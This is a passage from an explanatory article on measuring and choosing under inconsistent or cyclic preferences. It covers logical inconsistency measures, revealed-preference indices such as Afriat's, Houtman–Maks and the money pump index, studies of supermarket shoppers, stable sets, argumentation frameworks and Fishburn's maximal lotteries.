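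Other measures are based on how much of the vocabulary is in conflict. One uses Priest's Logic of Paradox, which has a third truth value, "both". We assign values to the basic statements (there is a painting, there is a lamp, there is a plant) so that every goal is at least true, meaning true or "both", while using "both" as rarely as possible. The measure is the share of basic statements with the value "both". Jacobs's first two goals require this value for the painting. The painting then makes the third goal at least true, so the lamp can be false. One of the three basic statements is "both", so the measure is 1/3, and the second conflict does not increase it.

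Hunter and Konieczny point out that counting minimal inconsistent subsets and measuring the vocabulary involved in contradictions each miss a distinction. Suppose two people each put their views on four subjects into one long statement, and one contradicts herself about one subject while the other contradicts himself about all four. Each statement forms one minimal inconsistent subset, so the counts are the same, while the vocabulary measure gives 1/4 for the first person and 1 for the second. But the vocabulary measure can't distinguish contradictions within one statement from contradictions spread over several, which matters if the statements come from different sources.

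Hunter and Konieczny combine the two approaches by using Shapley's method to divide the vocabulary measure. In Jacobs's list, "no painting" gets 7/12 of the blame, the painting 3/12, and "painting or lamp" and "no lamp" 1/12 each. When we counted conflicts, these shares were 5/12, 3/12, 2/12 and 2/12. The last two shares are smaller here because the conflict involving those goals adds nothing to the measure once the painting is in dispute.

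### Are larger conflicts milder?

A person might believe that one of a million lottery tickets will win, and also believe of each ticket that it will lose. These beliefs can't all be true, but each is well founded. If there were only two tickets, the same pattern would be absurd. Knight, whose work Hunter and Konieczny discuss, concluded that a conflict is milder if it takes more statements to produce it.

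Knight's measure is the highest number η such that one could consistently give every statement a probability of at least η. For a minimal inconsistent subset with m members, η is (m − 1)/m. At least one member must be false, so the members' probabilities of being false add up to at least 1, and at least one member has a probability of 1/m or more of being false. η is therefore 1/2 for "painting" and "no painting", 2/3 for Maya's cycle and almost 1 for the lottery. The advisor in Regenwetter and colleagues' example made each of three cyclic choices two-thirds of the time, which is exactly the limit for a cycle of three.

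Hunter and Konieczny's value only partly fits Knight's view. Each belief about the lottery has a value of about one millionth, but the values still add up to 1, the same total as for wanting both a painting and no painting. The totals are equal because their fifth condition gives every minimal inconsistent subset the same weight. Someone who agrees with Knight could drop that condition and add up 1/|M| for each subset M, so that Maya's cycle would count for 1/3 and the lottery for almost nothing.

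The case for treating large conflicts as mild seems weaker for preferences. The drinker with a thousand cups of coffee has 999 ties between neighboring cups and one clear preference for the first cup over the last. Her conflict is mild in that replacing each tie with a tiny preference would remove it. But splitting the blame equally assigns as much to her clear preference as to each tie, although it is the only one of the thousand comparisons in which she can taste a difference.

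A long cycle of strict preferences can still be harmful. If Maya had ten jobs in a circle instead of three, a recruiter could charge her ten fees on the way round, and she would still have to give up a preference to remove the cycle. The cycle's length seems most relevant if we are measuring how far we can trust each statement, and less relevant if we are measuring what the conflict could cost.

Calculating these measures can be hard, since even checking whether a list of logical statements is consistent can take impractically long in the worst case. Thimm and Wallner's *Some Complexity Results on Inconsistency Measurement* sorts 13 measures into three classes of difficulty. Knight's measure and a version of the vocabulary measure are in the easiest class, because a program can find them by solving a small number of standard yes-or-no problems, for which good software exists. Counting minimal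 inconsistent subsets is in the hardest class, and a long list can contain an enormous number of them. Once a program has listed the subsets, calculating Hunter and Konieczny's value takes only simple addition.

### Consistency in a record of purchases

Few people write down their goals, but shops record what their customers buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, economists say she has revealed a preference for the basket she bought. The preference is strict if the other basket would have cost less, because she could have bought it and had money left to buy more.

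The following example adapts one from *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026). When apples cost $1 a kilo and pears $2, a shopper buys one kilo of apples and two of pears. When apples cost $2 and pears $1, she buys two kilos of apples and one of pears. She spends $5 each time, though the other basket would have cost $4, so she has revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other.

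To test a longer record, let xᵢ be the basket bought on occasion i and pᵢ·xⱼ the cost of basket j at that day's prices. Basket i is revealed preferred to basket j if pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ, and strictly revealed preferred if pᵢ·xⱼ < pᵢ·xᵢ. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out any chain of revealed preferences that returns to its start and includes a strict preference. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous utility function, increasing in the quantity of each good, for which every purchase was the best she could afford.

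He and Hu (2026), in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index*, set out Afriat's way of finding such a function. We look for a utility level φᵢ for each basket and a positive number λᵢ for the value of a dollar on each occasion, such that for every pair:

φⱼ ≤ φᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ)

In other words, basket j can be better than basket i only if it would have cost more on occasion i, and then by no more than the extra money was worth. For the fruit shopper, the first basket would have to be worse than the second by at least λ₂, and the second worse than the first by at least λ₁, which is impossible. If suitable numbers exist, we can define the utility of any basket x as the smallest value of φᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·x − pᵢ·xᵢ) over all occasions i.

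### How far a record is from consistency

GARP tests only whether a record is consistent. Afriat later proposed an efficiency index to measure how badly a record fails. We count basket i as preferred to basket j only if pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ e(pᵢ·xᵢ), where e is a number between 0 and 1. The index is the largest e that removes every violation. For the fruit shopper, it is 0.8, because the basket she turned down cost 80% of what she spent. A score of 0.95 means that, under some utility function, she never passed up a better basket that was more than 5% cheaper than the one she bought. Because the same e applies to every purchase, one bad shopping trip can determine the score for a whole year.

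The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of choices that we can keep while leaving a consistent record:

HM = (size of the largest consistent subset) / (number of choices)

The largest share of choices that a ranking can fit is 1/2 for the fruit shopper and 5/6 for Maya, because dropping any one of her three cyclic choices leaves a record that a ranking fits. Some economists report the share removed instead. Unlike Afriat's index, this measure needs no prices, but it counts a small mistake the same as a large one.

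The money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced in 2011, gives a trader's profit from a cycle of purchases as a share of what the shopper spends in that cycle. For a cycle of m purchases, it is:

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₘ·(xₘ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₘ·xₘ]

A trader who knew the fruit shopper's plans could buy each basket when it cost $4 and sell it to her when it cost $5. The trader would make $2 from the $10 she spends, so the index is 20%.

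If a record contains several cycles, Echenique, Lee and Shum recommend taking the mean or median of their money pump indices. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example of three purchases that contain three cycles, with indices of 25%, 12.5% and 20%. The first two purchases contain only the 25% cycle, so the third purchase lowers the mean from 25% to about 19% and makes the shopper appear more consistent, even though it creates two more cycles. Hunter and Konieczny rule this out for their measures by requiring that adding statements to a list never lowers its inconsistency.

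The indices can also disagree about who is more consistent. Kader's shopper has an Afriat index of about 0.78, slightly worse than the fruit shopper's 0.8. But dropping the second purchase removes all three cycles, so the Houtman–Maks index is 2/3, better than the fruit shopper's 1/2.

Lanier and colleagues measure the total a trader could extract from the shopper instead of an average. They consider every way of swapping her baskets between dates and take the one that would save the most money. In Kader's example, the saving is $5 for the first two purchases and $7 for all three, so the third purchase no longer improves the score. They prove that this total is also the least she must have overpaid for the total utility she got over the whole period, whatever her utility function.

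Lanier and colleagues' measure assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the shopper on every occasion. Suppose someone buys one kilo of coffee at $1, gets a raise, and then buys two kilos at $2 each. She satisfies GARP, because she couldn't afford two kilos on the first occasion. But she would have saved $1 by buying two kilos at the lower price and one at the higher price, so their total is $1. A positive total therefore doesn't prove that her preferences are inconsistent.

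### Counting the options passed over

Apesteguia and Ballester (2013), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose an index for choices from any menu, with or without prices. Their swaps index compares the record with every possible ranking and counts the options that the person passed over although the ranking puts them higher. If f(S, c) is the share of the record in which she chooses option c from menu S, the index is:

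I = the minimum, over all rankings P, of Σ f(S, c) × (number of options in S that P ranks above c)

Maya made six choices between pairs, so each has a weight of 1/6. The ranking A > B > C > D fits all of them except her choice of C over A, where she passed over one higher-ranked option. No ranking does better, so her index is 1/6. Apesteguia and Ballester point out that almost every record has a single best ranking, but Maya's has three, because B > C > A > D and C > A > B > D fit her choices equally well.

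With pairs, the swaps index is the share of choices that Houtman and Maks would remove, but the two differ when menus are larger. Suppose a diner follows one ranking of ten dishes in 99 choices, including enough comparisons to establish the ranking. In the hundredth choice, all ten dishes are available and she doesn't take the best. The Houtman–Maks index is 99% whatever she takes. The swaps index is 1/100 if she takes the second-best dish and 9/100 if she takes the worst. Afriat's index would depend on the prices of the dishes, and could show more inconsistency for the smaller mistake.

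Apesteguia and Ballester prove that seven conditions determine the swaps index up to a scaling factor. One of these conditions explains how it differs from the Houtman–Maks index. Suppose a diner's other choices show that she ranks both soup and salad above pasta. If she chooses pasta from a menu of all three, the swaps index gives that choice the same weight as two separate choices, one of pasta over soup and one of pasta over salad. The Houtman–Maks index counts the single choice as one mistake and the two separate choices as two.

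The swaps index uses the whole record to rank each pair, so the ranking can contradict a person's only direct comparison of two options. Suppose someone chooses soup over salad 49 times, salad over pasta 49 times, and pasta over soup once. The ranking that best fits these choices is soup, salad, pasta. It contradicts one choice out of 99, so the index is 1/99. Setting that choice aside makes sense if it was a slip. But the restaurant may have offered pasta and soup together only once, and how often someone faces a choice needn't show how strongly they feel about it.

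### Computing the indices

Until recently, these indices were hard to calculate for long records. With 25 purchases, there are about 1.18 trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. Researchers have also proved that no method can quickly calculate the exact mean money pump index for every record unless P = NP, contrary to a famous conjecture in computer science. Kader estimates the mean by sampling. The method puts the purchases in a random order, then forms a cycle from every run of two or more neighbors and from every pair that aren't neighbors. Each order of n purchases gives (n − 1)² possible cycles. The method ignores cycles that don't violate GARP. Because short cycles appear more often than long ones, it weights each cycle by the inverse of its known frequency. It then repeats the process with new orders.

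The estimate approaches the true mean as the number of random orderings grows. It works well if many violations involve only a few purchases, as they usually do in shopping data. If all the violations were in very long cycles, random orderings would rarely reveal them.

The Houtman–Maks index is equally hard to compute in the worst case. A method by He and Hu speeds up the search by simplifying Afriat's inequalities. Whether a record satisfies GARP depends only on which baskets would have cost more, less or the same, not on how large the differences are. The method therefore replaces these differences with standard numbers, chosen so that all the λᵢ can equal 1. On 119 simulated records of nearly consistent choices, it took 33 seconds on average, compared with 1,405 seconds for the best earlier method. Random choices are harder, and with five goods and 500 or more purchases, neither method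 could prove an answer within an hour.

For the swaps index, Apesteguia and Ballester show that finding the best ranking is equivalent to the linear ordering problem, for which many exact and approximate methods exist.

In He and Hu's simulations with two goods and 200 purchases, an average of 52% of completely random choices formed a consistent record, so a Houtman–Maks index of one half can be no better than chance. For simulated shoppers with two goods and the same tendency to deviate from their preferences, the average index fell from 0.95 after 200 purchases to 0.89 after 500 and 0.83 after 1,000. Each purchase in a longer record has more others it can conflict with, so comparing people with records of different lengths can be misleading.

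### What shopping records show

Echenique, Lee and Shum applied the money pump index to the grocery purchases of 494 American households. Kader repeated the analysis on the same data, which cover 26 weeks and 375 goods, and 396 households (80%) violated GARP. Among those, households' mean money pump index averaged about 6%, with a median of 5.5% and a maximum of 28%. Echenique, Lee and Shum had considered only cycles of up to four purchases, but including longer cycles barely changed the average, from 6.10% to 6.07%.

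Most households were therefore inconsistent, but only slightly. Afriat's index suggests the same, with an average of 0.976 in the original study. The 6% is what a trader who knew a household's plans and could trade at every price could extract. It doesn't mean that the households lost 6% of their grocery money.

Economists have used such scores as a sign of how well people make decisions in general, and have linked them to wealth and education. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested whether a person who is consistent in one setting is also consistent in another. They began with 6,144 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China who had bought meat and vegetables every month for two years, and recruited 1,055 of them for an experiment. In each of 22 rounds, participants divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange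 rates into cash. Only one account would pay out, and each had a 50% chance of being chosen.

The average scores were similar in the two settings:

| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Average Afriat index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| No violations of GARP | 28.2% | 15.5% |

The correlation between people's consistency scores in the experiment and in the supermarket was close to zero and statistically insignificant on all four indices: Afriat's index, the Houtman–Maks index, the money pump index and an index based on the cheapest set of revealed preferences to delete. The choice of index mattered little, since within each setting scores on the four indices had an average correlation of 0.81 with each other.

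Scores did carry over somewhat within a setting. Chen and colleagues gave another 302 customers three tasks: the same task as before, one dividing money between themselves and a stranger, and one dividing a budget between ham and tomatoes. Scores on these tasks correlated with one another at 0.25 to 0.41. In the supermarket, customers' scores from one pair of years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19 with their scores from another pair.

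Supermarket scores are too unstable to correlate strongly with anything, but that is unlikely to be the only reason they showed no link with scores in the experiment. If repeated scores have a correlation of about 0.15 in the supermarket and 0.4 in experiments, and a single trait accounts for everything stable in both, then scores in the two settings should have a correlation of about √(0.15 × 0.4), or 0.24. A study of 1,055 people would almost certainly have detected that. Chen and colleagues also found that supermarket scores became more stable when they measured the fit to more specific kinds of preferences, yet these scores still didn't predict those in the experiment. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that neither score measures a general ability to choose consistently.

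### Errors and real conflicts

A score can measure how far a record of choices is from consistency, and some methods can locate the choices responsible, but neither can explain why the person made them. Suppose someone else ranks Maya's jobs in the order B, C, A, D, but misreads a salary and chooses A over B. She otherwise follows her ranking, choosing B over C, C over A, and each of these jobs over D. Her record is identical to Maya's, so every index that uses only the choices gives both women the same score, even though she made a mistake and Maya has reasons for all three preferences in the cycle.

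Prices create a similar ambiguity, because the fruit shopper may have coherent preferences but out-of-date information. Her purchases make sense if she noticed the price changes too late, and so believed that apples cost $2 when they cost $1, and $1 when they cost $2. At the prices she had in mind, each basket she bought cost $4 and the other would have cost $5. Lanier and colleagues show that if a shopper's perceived prices vary in the same way as the real ones but at the wrong times, one can recover her utility function from a long enough record.

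Apesteguia and Ballester prove a similar result for the swaps index. Suppose a person has a true ranking, but random errors affect how good each option seems when she chooses, independently and in the same way for every option. She then chooses better options at least as often as worse ones from any menu, so no ranking has a lower index than her true one. But the theorem assumes that a true ranking exists. If the cycle reflects a real conflict, the index still produces a closest ranking, and we can't tell from the number that the assumption was wrong.

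The result also depends on which rankings we allow. The impatient apple-eater has a swaps index of zero, because a single ranking fits both her preferences. If we allow only rankings with a constant discount rate, the index becomes positive. Apesteguia and Ballester studied a common model of people like her, in which every future reward loses a fixed share of its value because it isn't immediate, in addition to ordinary discounting. If each date appears equally often and the dates extend far enough ahead, the closest ranking with constant discounting uses the person's long-run rate. Her impatience today therefore counts as the error because of the benchmark we chose, not because of any evidence that she regrets it.

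Chen and colleagues used another test to try to separate randomness from approximate consistency. For each customer, they kept the budgets fixed and shuffled 10,000 times the shares spent on each good between rounds or months. They counted a customer as an approximate utility maximizer if fewer than 5% of the shuffled records had a higher Afriat index than the real one. In the experiment 77% of people passed, and in the supermarket 23% did, although the average Afriat indices were almost the same. A high index in the supermarket may therefore mean only that a customer spends similar shares on meat and vegetables every month. Failing the test doesn't show that a customer chose carelessly, because seasons, discounts and the time of day also affected how consistent the purchases looked.

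A perfect score is ambiguous too. Someone who puts 50 tokens in each account in every round never violates GARP, even if she ignores the exchange rates to finish sooner. A record of choices also can't show that Jacobs is torn over the painting. A measure based on stated goals would count that conflict only if someone had asked Jacobs about both wants.

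## What can be chosen when preferences run in a circle?

Maya still has to take one of the four jobs. The usual rule is to choose what economists call a maximal option, meaning one to which the person doesn't strictly prefer any other available option. Maya has none, because she strictly prefers C to A, A to B, B to C, and all three to D. *Cognitive Equilibrium* (Vartiainen, 2006) describes how a cycle seems to stop a person from committing to any option, because there is always another they would rather have.

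She could compare the jobs two at a time, dropping the loser, but then the order of comparison would determine which job she chose. If she compares A with B first, A wins and then loses to C, so she ends with C. If she starts with B and C, she ends with A, and if she starts with C and A, she ends with B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern met a similar problem in the 1944 book that contains their axioms for gambles. In many games, some group of players can object to any division of the winnings because they could secure a different one that they prefer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore evaluated whole sets of options instead of single ones. A set V is stable if it meets two conditions:

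- Internal stability: no option in V beats another option in V.
- External stability: for every option outside V, some option in V beats it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought of a stable set as an accepted standard of behavior. An option outside the set may beat one inside it, but then another option inside the set beats the outside option.

### Odd and even cycles

A set of options can have no stable set, one, or several. Richardson (1946), in *On Weakly Ordered Systems*, gives the smallest examples.

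Maya's jobs have no stable set. A stable set can't contain two of A, B and C, because one of them would beat the other. It can't contain only A, because A doesn't beat C, and B alone or C alone fails for the same reason. D beats nothing, so including it doesn't help.

A four-way cycle can have two stable sets. Suppose someone prefers flat P to Q, Q to R, R to S and S to P, but has no preference between P and R or between Q and S. P and R form a stable set, because P beats Q and R beats S. Q and S form another, because Q beats R and S beats P.

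If preferences contain no cycles, there is exactly one stable set. To find it, keep all the unbeaten options, discard everything they beat, and repeat with whatever is left. Suppose a guest prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, but has no preference between tea and cocoa. The stable set contains tea and cocoa, because tea eliminates coffee, the only option that beats cocoa. Choosing only unbeaten options would leave just tea. *Stable Sets of Weak Tournaments* (Lahiri, 2004) proves that, for people who compare every pair of options, with ties allowed, every menu has a unique stable set containing exactly its unbeaten options if and only if strict preference is transitive.

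What we can choose from a cycle depends on whether its length is odd or even. In an even cycle with no other comparisons, we can keep every second option, but in an odd cycle we eventually have to keep two neighbors or leave out two in a row.

Richardson's 1946 theorem covers cases where every loop of comparisons has even length, even if we ignore which option wins each comparison. The options then divide into two groups, with comparisons only between the groups. We can build a stable set by starting with the whole second group. We then find an option in the first group that nothing in the current set beats, add it, and remove everything it beats. We repeat this until there is no such option left to add. Every option outside the final set loses to something in it.

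That theorem excludes most ordinary preferences, since anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and A to C has a loop of three comparisons. In *Solutions of irreflexive relations* (1953), Richardson proved more generally that any finite set of options with no cycle of odd length has at least one stable set.

An odd cycle doesn't always prevent a stable set. *Revisiting classical results on kernels in digraphs* (2025) reports a generalization by Galeana-Sánchez and Neumann-Lara that allows odd cycles if they contain enough extra comparisons in the right places. Suppose five options form a cycle in which each beats the next, and suppose the first also beats the third and the second also beats the fourth. The first and fourth then form a stable set. A three-way cycle like Maya's can't have extra comparisons, because it already includes every pair.

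Stable sets are of little use to someone who has a strict preference between every two options, because internal stability would limit the set to one option, which would have to beat all the others. They can help only people who have ties or gaps in their preferences, and even then they may not rule out much. The coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar has only one strict preference among her thousand cups, for the first over the last, so her stable set leaves out only the last cup.

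### Explaining choices with stable sets

Stable sets can explain some patterns of choice that the rule of choosing unbeaten options can't. For example, the guest would turn down cocoa if the only alternative were coffee, but would accept it if tea were available too. The unbeaten-option rule can't explain this, because an option that nothing beats in a large menu is also unbeaten in any smaller menu that includes it. Knoblauch (2020), in *Von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set rationalization of choice functions*, characterizes the choices that stable sets can explain when preferences have no cycles. Without cycles, each menu has exactly one stable set, so a person's preferences determine what she would accept from every menu. This result doesn't apply to Maya's preferences because they contain a cycle.

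In *Von Neumann–Morgenstern Hypergraphs*, Vannucci (2025) allows cycles and asks when several sets can all be stable under the same preferences. Call two options compatible if at least one of the sets contains both. The sets can all be stable if and only if, for each set, no option outside it is compatible with every option inside it. The two pairs of flats, P with R and Q with S, meet this condition. The three pairs that can be formed from three options do not. If all three pairs were stable, no option could beat another, so there would be no reason to leave the third option out of any pair.

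### Weaker kinds of stability

Because cycles like Maya's have no stable set, economists have proposed weaker conditions. Most of them use chains of preferences. Say that x reaches y if a chain of strict preferences leads from x to y, so that x either beats y or beats something that reaches y. A reaches C because A beats B and B beats C. In fact, each of Maya's three good jobs reaches the other two. Andrikopoulos and Sampanis (2025), in *A Characterization Framework for Stable Sets and Their Variants*, define the main proposals:

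- Generalized stable set: no member reaches another, and some member reaches each outsider. Van Deemen (1991), in *A note on generalized stable sets*, introduced this version.
- Top cycle, or Schwartz set: take every set whose members no outsider beats and that contains no smaller set of this kind, then combine them.
- m-stable set: if one member reaches another, the second also reaches the first, and no outsider reaches a member. Peris and Subiza (2012), in *M-stability*, proposed it because stable sets may not exist, may not be unique and may contain too many options.
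- w-stable set: no member reaches another, and if an outsider reaches a member, that member also reaches the outsider. Han and Van Deemen (2016), in *On the solution of w-stable sets*, proposed it because members of an m-stable set can beat each other.

The table applies these rules to Maya's jobs and to a person who has no preference between a career in law and one in philosophy:

| Rule | Maya | Law or philosophy |
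|---|---|---|
| Stable set | none | both together |
| Generalized stable set | A, B or C alone | both together |
| Top cycle | A, B and C together | both together |
| m-stable set | A, B and C together | either alone, or both |
| w-stable set | A, B or C alone | either alone, or both |

For Maya, A alone is a generalized stable set because A reaches B, C and D. It is also w-stable, because only B and C reach A, and A reaches both of them. It isn't m-stable, because B and C reach A from outside the set.

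One objection to these rules is that they often give several answers. This doesn't seem serious for Maya, because she can accept only one job. Whether the rules give three separate sets (A, B or C alone) or one set containing all three, in practice she may take any of the three and shouldn't take D.

The opposite complaint is that the top cycle can include too many options. If Maya hadn't received offer D, it would contain every job. But each of A, B and C beats one of the others and loses to the other, so any rule that uses only these comparisons, and ignores the names of the jobs, has to treat the three alike. To choose one, she needs more information, such as the size of the differences between her scores.

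More seriously, some of the weaker rules allow plainly bad choices. Han and van Deemen (2021), in *The solution of generalized stable sets and its refinement*, point out that a generalized stable set can contain Pareto-suboptimal options. An option is Pareto-suboptimal if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose Maya receives a fifth offer, E, which scores 8 for pay, 1 for interest and 5.5 for free time. A is better on all three criteria, so Maya shouldn't take E when A is available, whatever she thinks about the cycle. But E beats B on pay and free time, B beats C, and C beats A, so E reaches every other job. E alone is therefore both a generalized stable set and a w-stable set, and it belongs to the top cycle.

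### Thinking one step further

Vartiainen's solution rules out E. He imagines a person reasoning alone, with one option "on the table" at a time. She can accept that option or replace it with another. A plan for these choices is a cognitive equilibrium if she could never do better by departing from it once and then returning to it.

Suppose Maya's current option is A and she is tempted by C. Under one such plan, if she switched to C, she would go on to B, which she prefers to C, and stop there. Since she prefers A to B, she keeps A. She would stop at B because, if she switched to A, the plan would then take her to C, which she likes less than B.

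The plan has to depend on how she got to each job. She accepts A if it was the starting option, but moves on to C if she reached A by switching from B. Vartiainen proves that a plan that depends only on the current option works only if one option beats all the others.

He also describes exactly which options such plans can lead to. A set of options is a consistent choice set if, whenever an option y beats a member x, some member z beats y but loses to x. If Maya switched from x to y, she could then expect to move on to z, which is worse than x. For people who strictly prefer one option in every pair, at least one such set exists, and if one option beats all the others, the set contains only that option.

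A, B and C pass this test together. E can't belong to any consistent choice set, because A beats E and the only job that beats A is C, which also beats E. Switching from E to A therefore can't end in something worse than E. Vartiainen's solution doesn't choose between A, B and C either, but it avoids the worst result of the rules based on chains.

Maya must also believe that she would carry out the plan, and Vartiainen allows only a finite number of departures from it. He argues that someone who could rethink her plan endlessly would also need a way to choose between plans, and then a way to choose that way of choosing.

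*An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition* argues that the original definition of a stable set neglects the destabilizing effect of indirect dominance. For the person choosing between four flats, the stable set is P and R. S is excluded because R beats it, even though she prefers S to P. But if she moved from P to S and then to R, she would end up with a flat she likes no less than P, so the fact that R beats S doesn't give her a reason to stay in P.

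### When there are infinitely many options

A finite list of options always has a top cycle, a generalized stable set and a w-stable set, but an infinite list may not. For example, if someone can ask for any amount of money and always prefers more, every amount loses to a larger one and can't beat it in return, even through a chain of preferences.

In *A Topological Characterization of the Existence of w-stable sets*, Andrikopoulos and Sampanis (2024) use topology to prove a condition for w-stable sets to exist when there are infinitely many options. A topology specifies which sets of options are open. It is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers all the options, a finite number of those sets already do. A w-stable set exists if and only if there is a compact topology in which, for every option x, the options that x reaches but that don't reach x form an open set.

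To see why the condition is sufficient, say that x strictly reaches y if x reaches y but y doesn't reach x. Suppose that for every option, another one strictly reaches it. The open sets in the condition then cover all the options, so by compactness a finite number of them do. This gives a finite list of options, and for every option, including those on the list, something on the list strictly reaches it. Because the list is finite, if we follow these links backward we must eventually repeat an option, which gives a cycle. But a cycle of strict reaching is impossible, because everything in a cycle reaches everything else. So there must be an option that nothing strictly reaches, and that option forms a w-stable set on its own.

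The converse is less informative because Andrikopoulos and Sampanis prove it by starting with a w-stable set and defining a topology from it. The open sets are the set of all options and every set that contains no member of the w-stable set. The theorem is therefore most useful when the options already have a natural topology, as amounts of money and hours of work do.

In *Characterizing Von Neumann-Morgenstern Stable Sets in Infinite Sets*, Andrikopoulos and Sampanis (2026) study when the maximal options exist and form a stable set of the original kind. They assume Suzumura consistency, which Bradley defends, and a technical condition on the order of the options. Under these assumptions, such a stable set exists if and only if there is a compact topology that meets two continuity conditions. Suzumura consistency rules out cycles of strict preference, so the theorem helps people with infinitely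 many options and gaps in their preferences, but not people like Maya.

### Arguments that attack each other

Computer scientists use the same mathematics to study disagreement. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, represents a debate as a set of arguments and a record of which attack which. A stable extension is a stable set with "attacks" in place of "beats", so its arguments don't attack one another and together they attack every argument outside the set. Dung proves that the stable extensions of a suitable set of arguments coincide with von Neumann and Morgenstern's solutions for games.

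Unlike strict preferences, attacks can be mutual. The case for hanging Jacobs's painting and the case for a bare wall attack each other, forming a cycle of length two. Because that length is even, there are two stable extensions, one for the painting and one for the bare wall. The preference relation could represent Jacobs only as indifferent, but the argument graph includes both sides of the conflict.

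If each of Maya's preferences becomes an attack by one job's argument on another's, she again has no stable extension. Dung's less strict alternative, the preferred extension, is a set of arguments that don't attack one another and that together attack all their attackers. No further arguments can be added without breaking these conditions. Every debate has at least one preferred extension. But defending A against C requires B, which A attacks. The same problem arises for B and C, so Maya's only preferred extension is the empty set. It contains nothing that attacks D, so unlike the top cycle, this approach doesn't even rule out the worst job.

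Dung argued, against the common view, that a knowledge base can lack a stable extension without containing a bug, and pointed to meaningful games that have no stable set. Someone with cyclic preferences can give the same reply, because the lack of a stable set isn't separate evidence that one of the preferences is a mistake.

Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, adds the values that arguments promote. Some people want to raise taxes to promote equality, and others want to lower them to promote enterprise. They may agree about the effects of each policy and that equality and enterprise are both good, but still disagree about which matters more. Each argument in the framework promotes one value. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's, and otherwise succeeds. *Value-based argumentation*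 (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2021) defines success in the same way.

If every cycle contains arguments for at least two different values, ranking the values breaks all the cycles. In each cycle, some argument for a lower-ranked value attacks one for a higher-ranked value, and that attack fails. Bench-Capon shows that there is then exactly one preferred extension, which isn't empty. It can be found by accepting every argument that faces no successful attack, discarding the arguments these defeat, and repeating. The same method finds the stable set when preferences have no cycles.

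We can apply this to Maya by letting each job's argument promote the value on which it scores 9: pay for A, interest for B and free time for C. Leaving D aside, the result depends only on which value she ranks first:

| Top value | Arguments accepted |
|---|---|
| pay | A and C |
| interest | A and B |
| free time | B and C |

Ranking Maya's values removes the cycle but leaves two jobs, one of which is always the worst of the three for the value she ranks first. If that value is interest, the framework keeps A, which scores 2 for interest, because B defeats C, the only job that attacks A. Both A and B remain because the framework treats them as compatible once the attack between them fails. If we add that Maya can take only one job, every argument attacks every other, and the framework leaves only the job that is best for her top value, regardless of how she compares the jobs.

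Maya also hasn't ranked her values. If she has no preference between them, every attack succeeds and the cycle returns. Bench-Capon's approach most helps someone who has firmer views about values than about particular options.

### Choosing by lottery

Peter Fishburn, an American decision theorist, developed a version of utility theory that doesn't require transitive preferences. Instead of giving each option a utility, it gives each pair of options a number φ(x, y) for how strongly the person prefers x to y. Reversing the pair changes the sign, so φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). For lotteries p and q, the strength of preference is the average over all pairs of prizes:

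φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y)

The person prefers p to q if this number is positive. If φ(x, y) always equals u(x) − u(y) for some utility function u, the theory reduces to expected utility. Otherwise it allows cycles.

A lottery p is maximal if no other lottery beats it, meaning that φ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q. With a finite number of options, at least one maximal lottery always exists. LaValle and Fishburn (1988), in *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences*, note that researchers had known this for 30 years. Finding a maximal lottery is mathematically the same as finding the best mixed strategy for a game such as rock–paper–scissors.

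Suppose each of Maya's strict preferences has a strength of 1. Her maximal lottery gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each. Compared with A for certain, it has a 1/3 chance of giving her B, which is worse, and a 1/3 chance of giving her C, which is better. These cancel out, so φ is 0. The same is true for B and C, and the lottery beats D. No other lottery ties with or beats every option.

The equal probabilities depend on her preferences being equally strong. If her preference for A over B were twice as strong as each of the other two, the maximal lottery would give C a probability of 1/2, and A and B 1/4 each. The stronger preference for A over B would make her most likely to get C, even though C isn't part of that comparison. This is because B now loses more heavily to A, which makes C safer, since only B beats C.

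Many people would object to choosing a career by lottery, and Maya's preferences give her only a weak reason to do it. She is indifferent between the lottery and taking A, and the lottery's only advantage is that she prefers no alternative to it. If she draws A, she will again prefer C, so she has to treat the draw as binding. Gustafsson rejects this kind of resolute choice.

Lotteries seem more reasonable for choices a person makes repeatedly. Someone with cyclic preferences among three lunch places could visit each a third of the time, and a bad draw would affect only one meal. Some AI researchers now train systems toward lotteries of this kind.

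The choice can also depend on how Maya divides up the decision. LaValle and Fishburn compare choosing from all the options at once with first choosing a smaller set and then an option from it. Suppose Maya has to decide today whether to accept C or keep A and B open until tomorrow. If she looks ahead, she knows she would choose A tomorrow. She prefers C to A, so she accepts C today. If she had to decide about A first, she would accept A, because she prefers it to B, which she would choose over C tomorrow. When she chooses from all three jobs at once, each has an equal chance of being chosen.

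LaValle and Fishburn prove that these procedures agree if preferences are transitive, and acknowledge that this counts in favor of transitivity. They still think a theory of how people should choose should allow cycles, because there are so many good reasons for them. Their result suggests that anyone helping a person with cyclic preferences should watch how the decision is split into stages, because the split may determine the outcome.

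### Keeping only unambiguous comparisons

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule based on a person's choices from every menu. Under this rule, x counts as better than y only if she never chooses y when x is available. The rule requires neither a lottery nor a new kind of stability.

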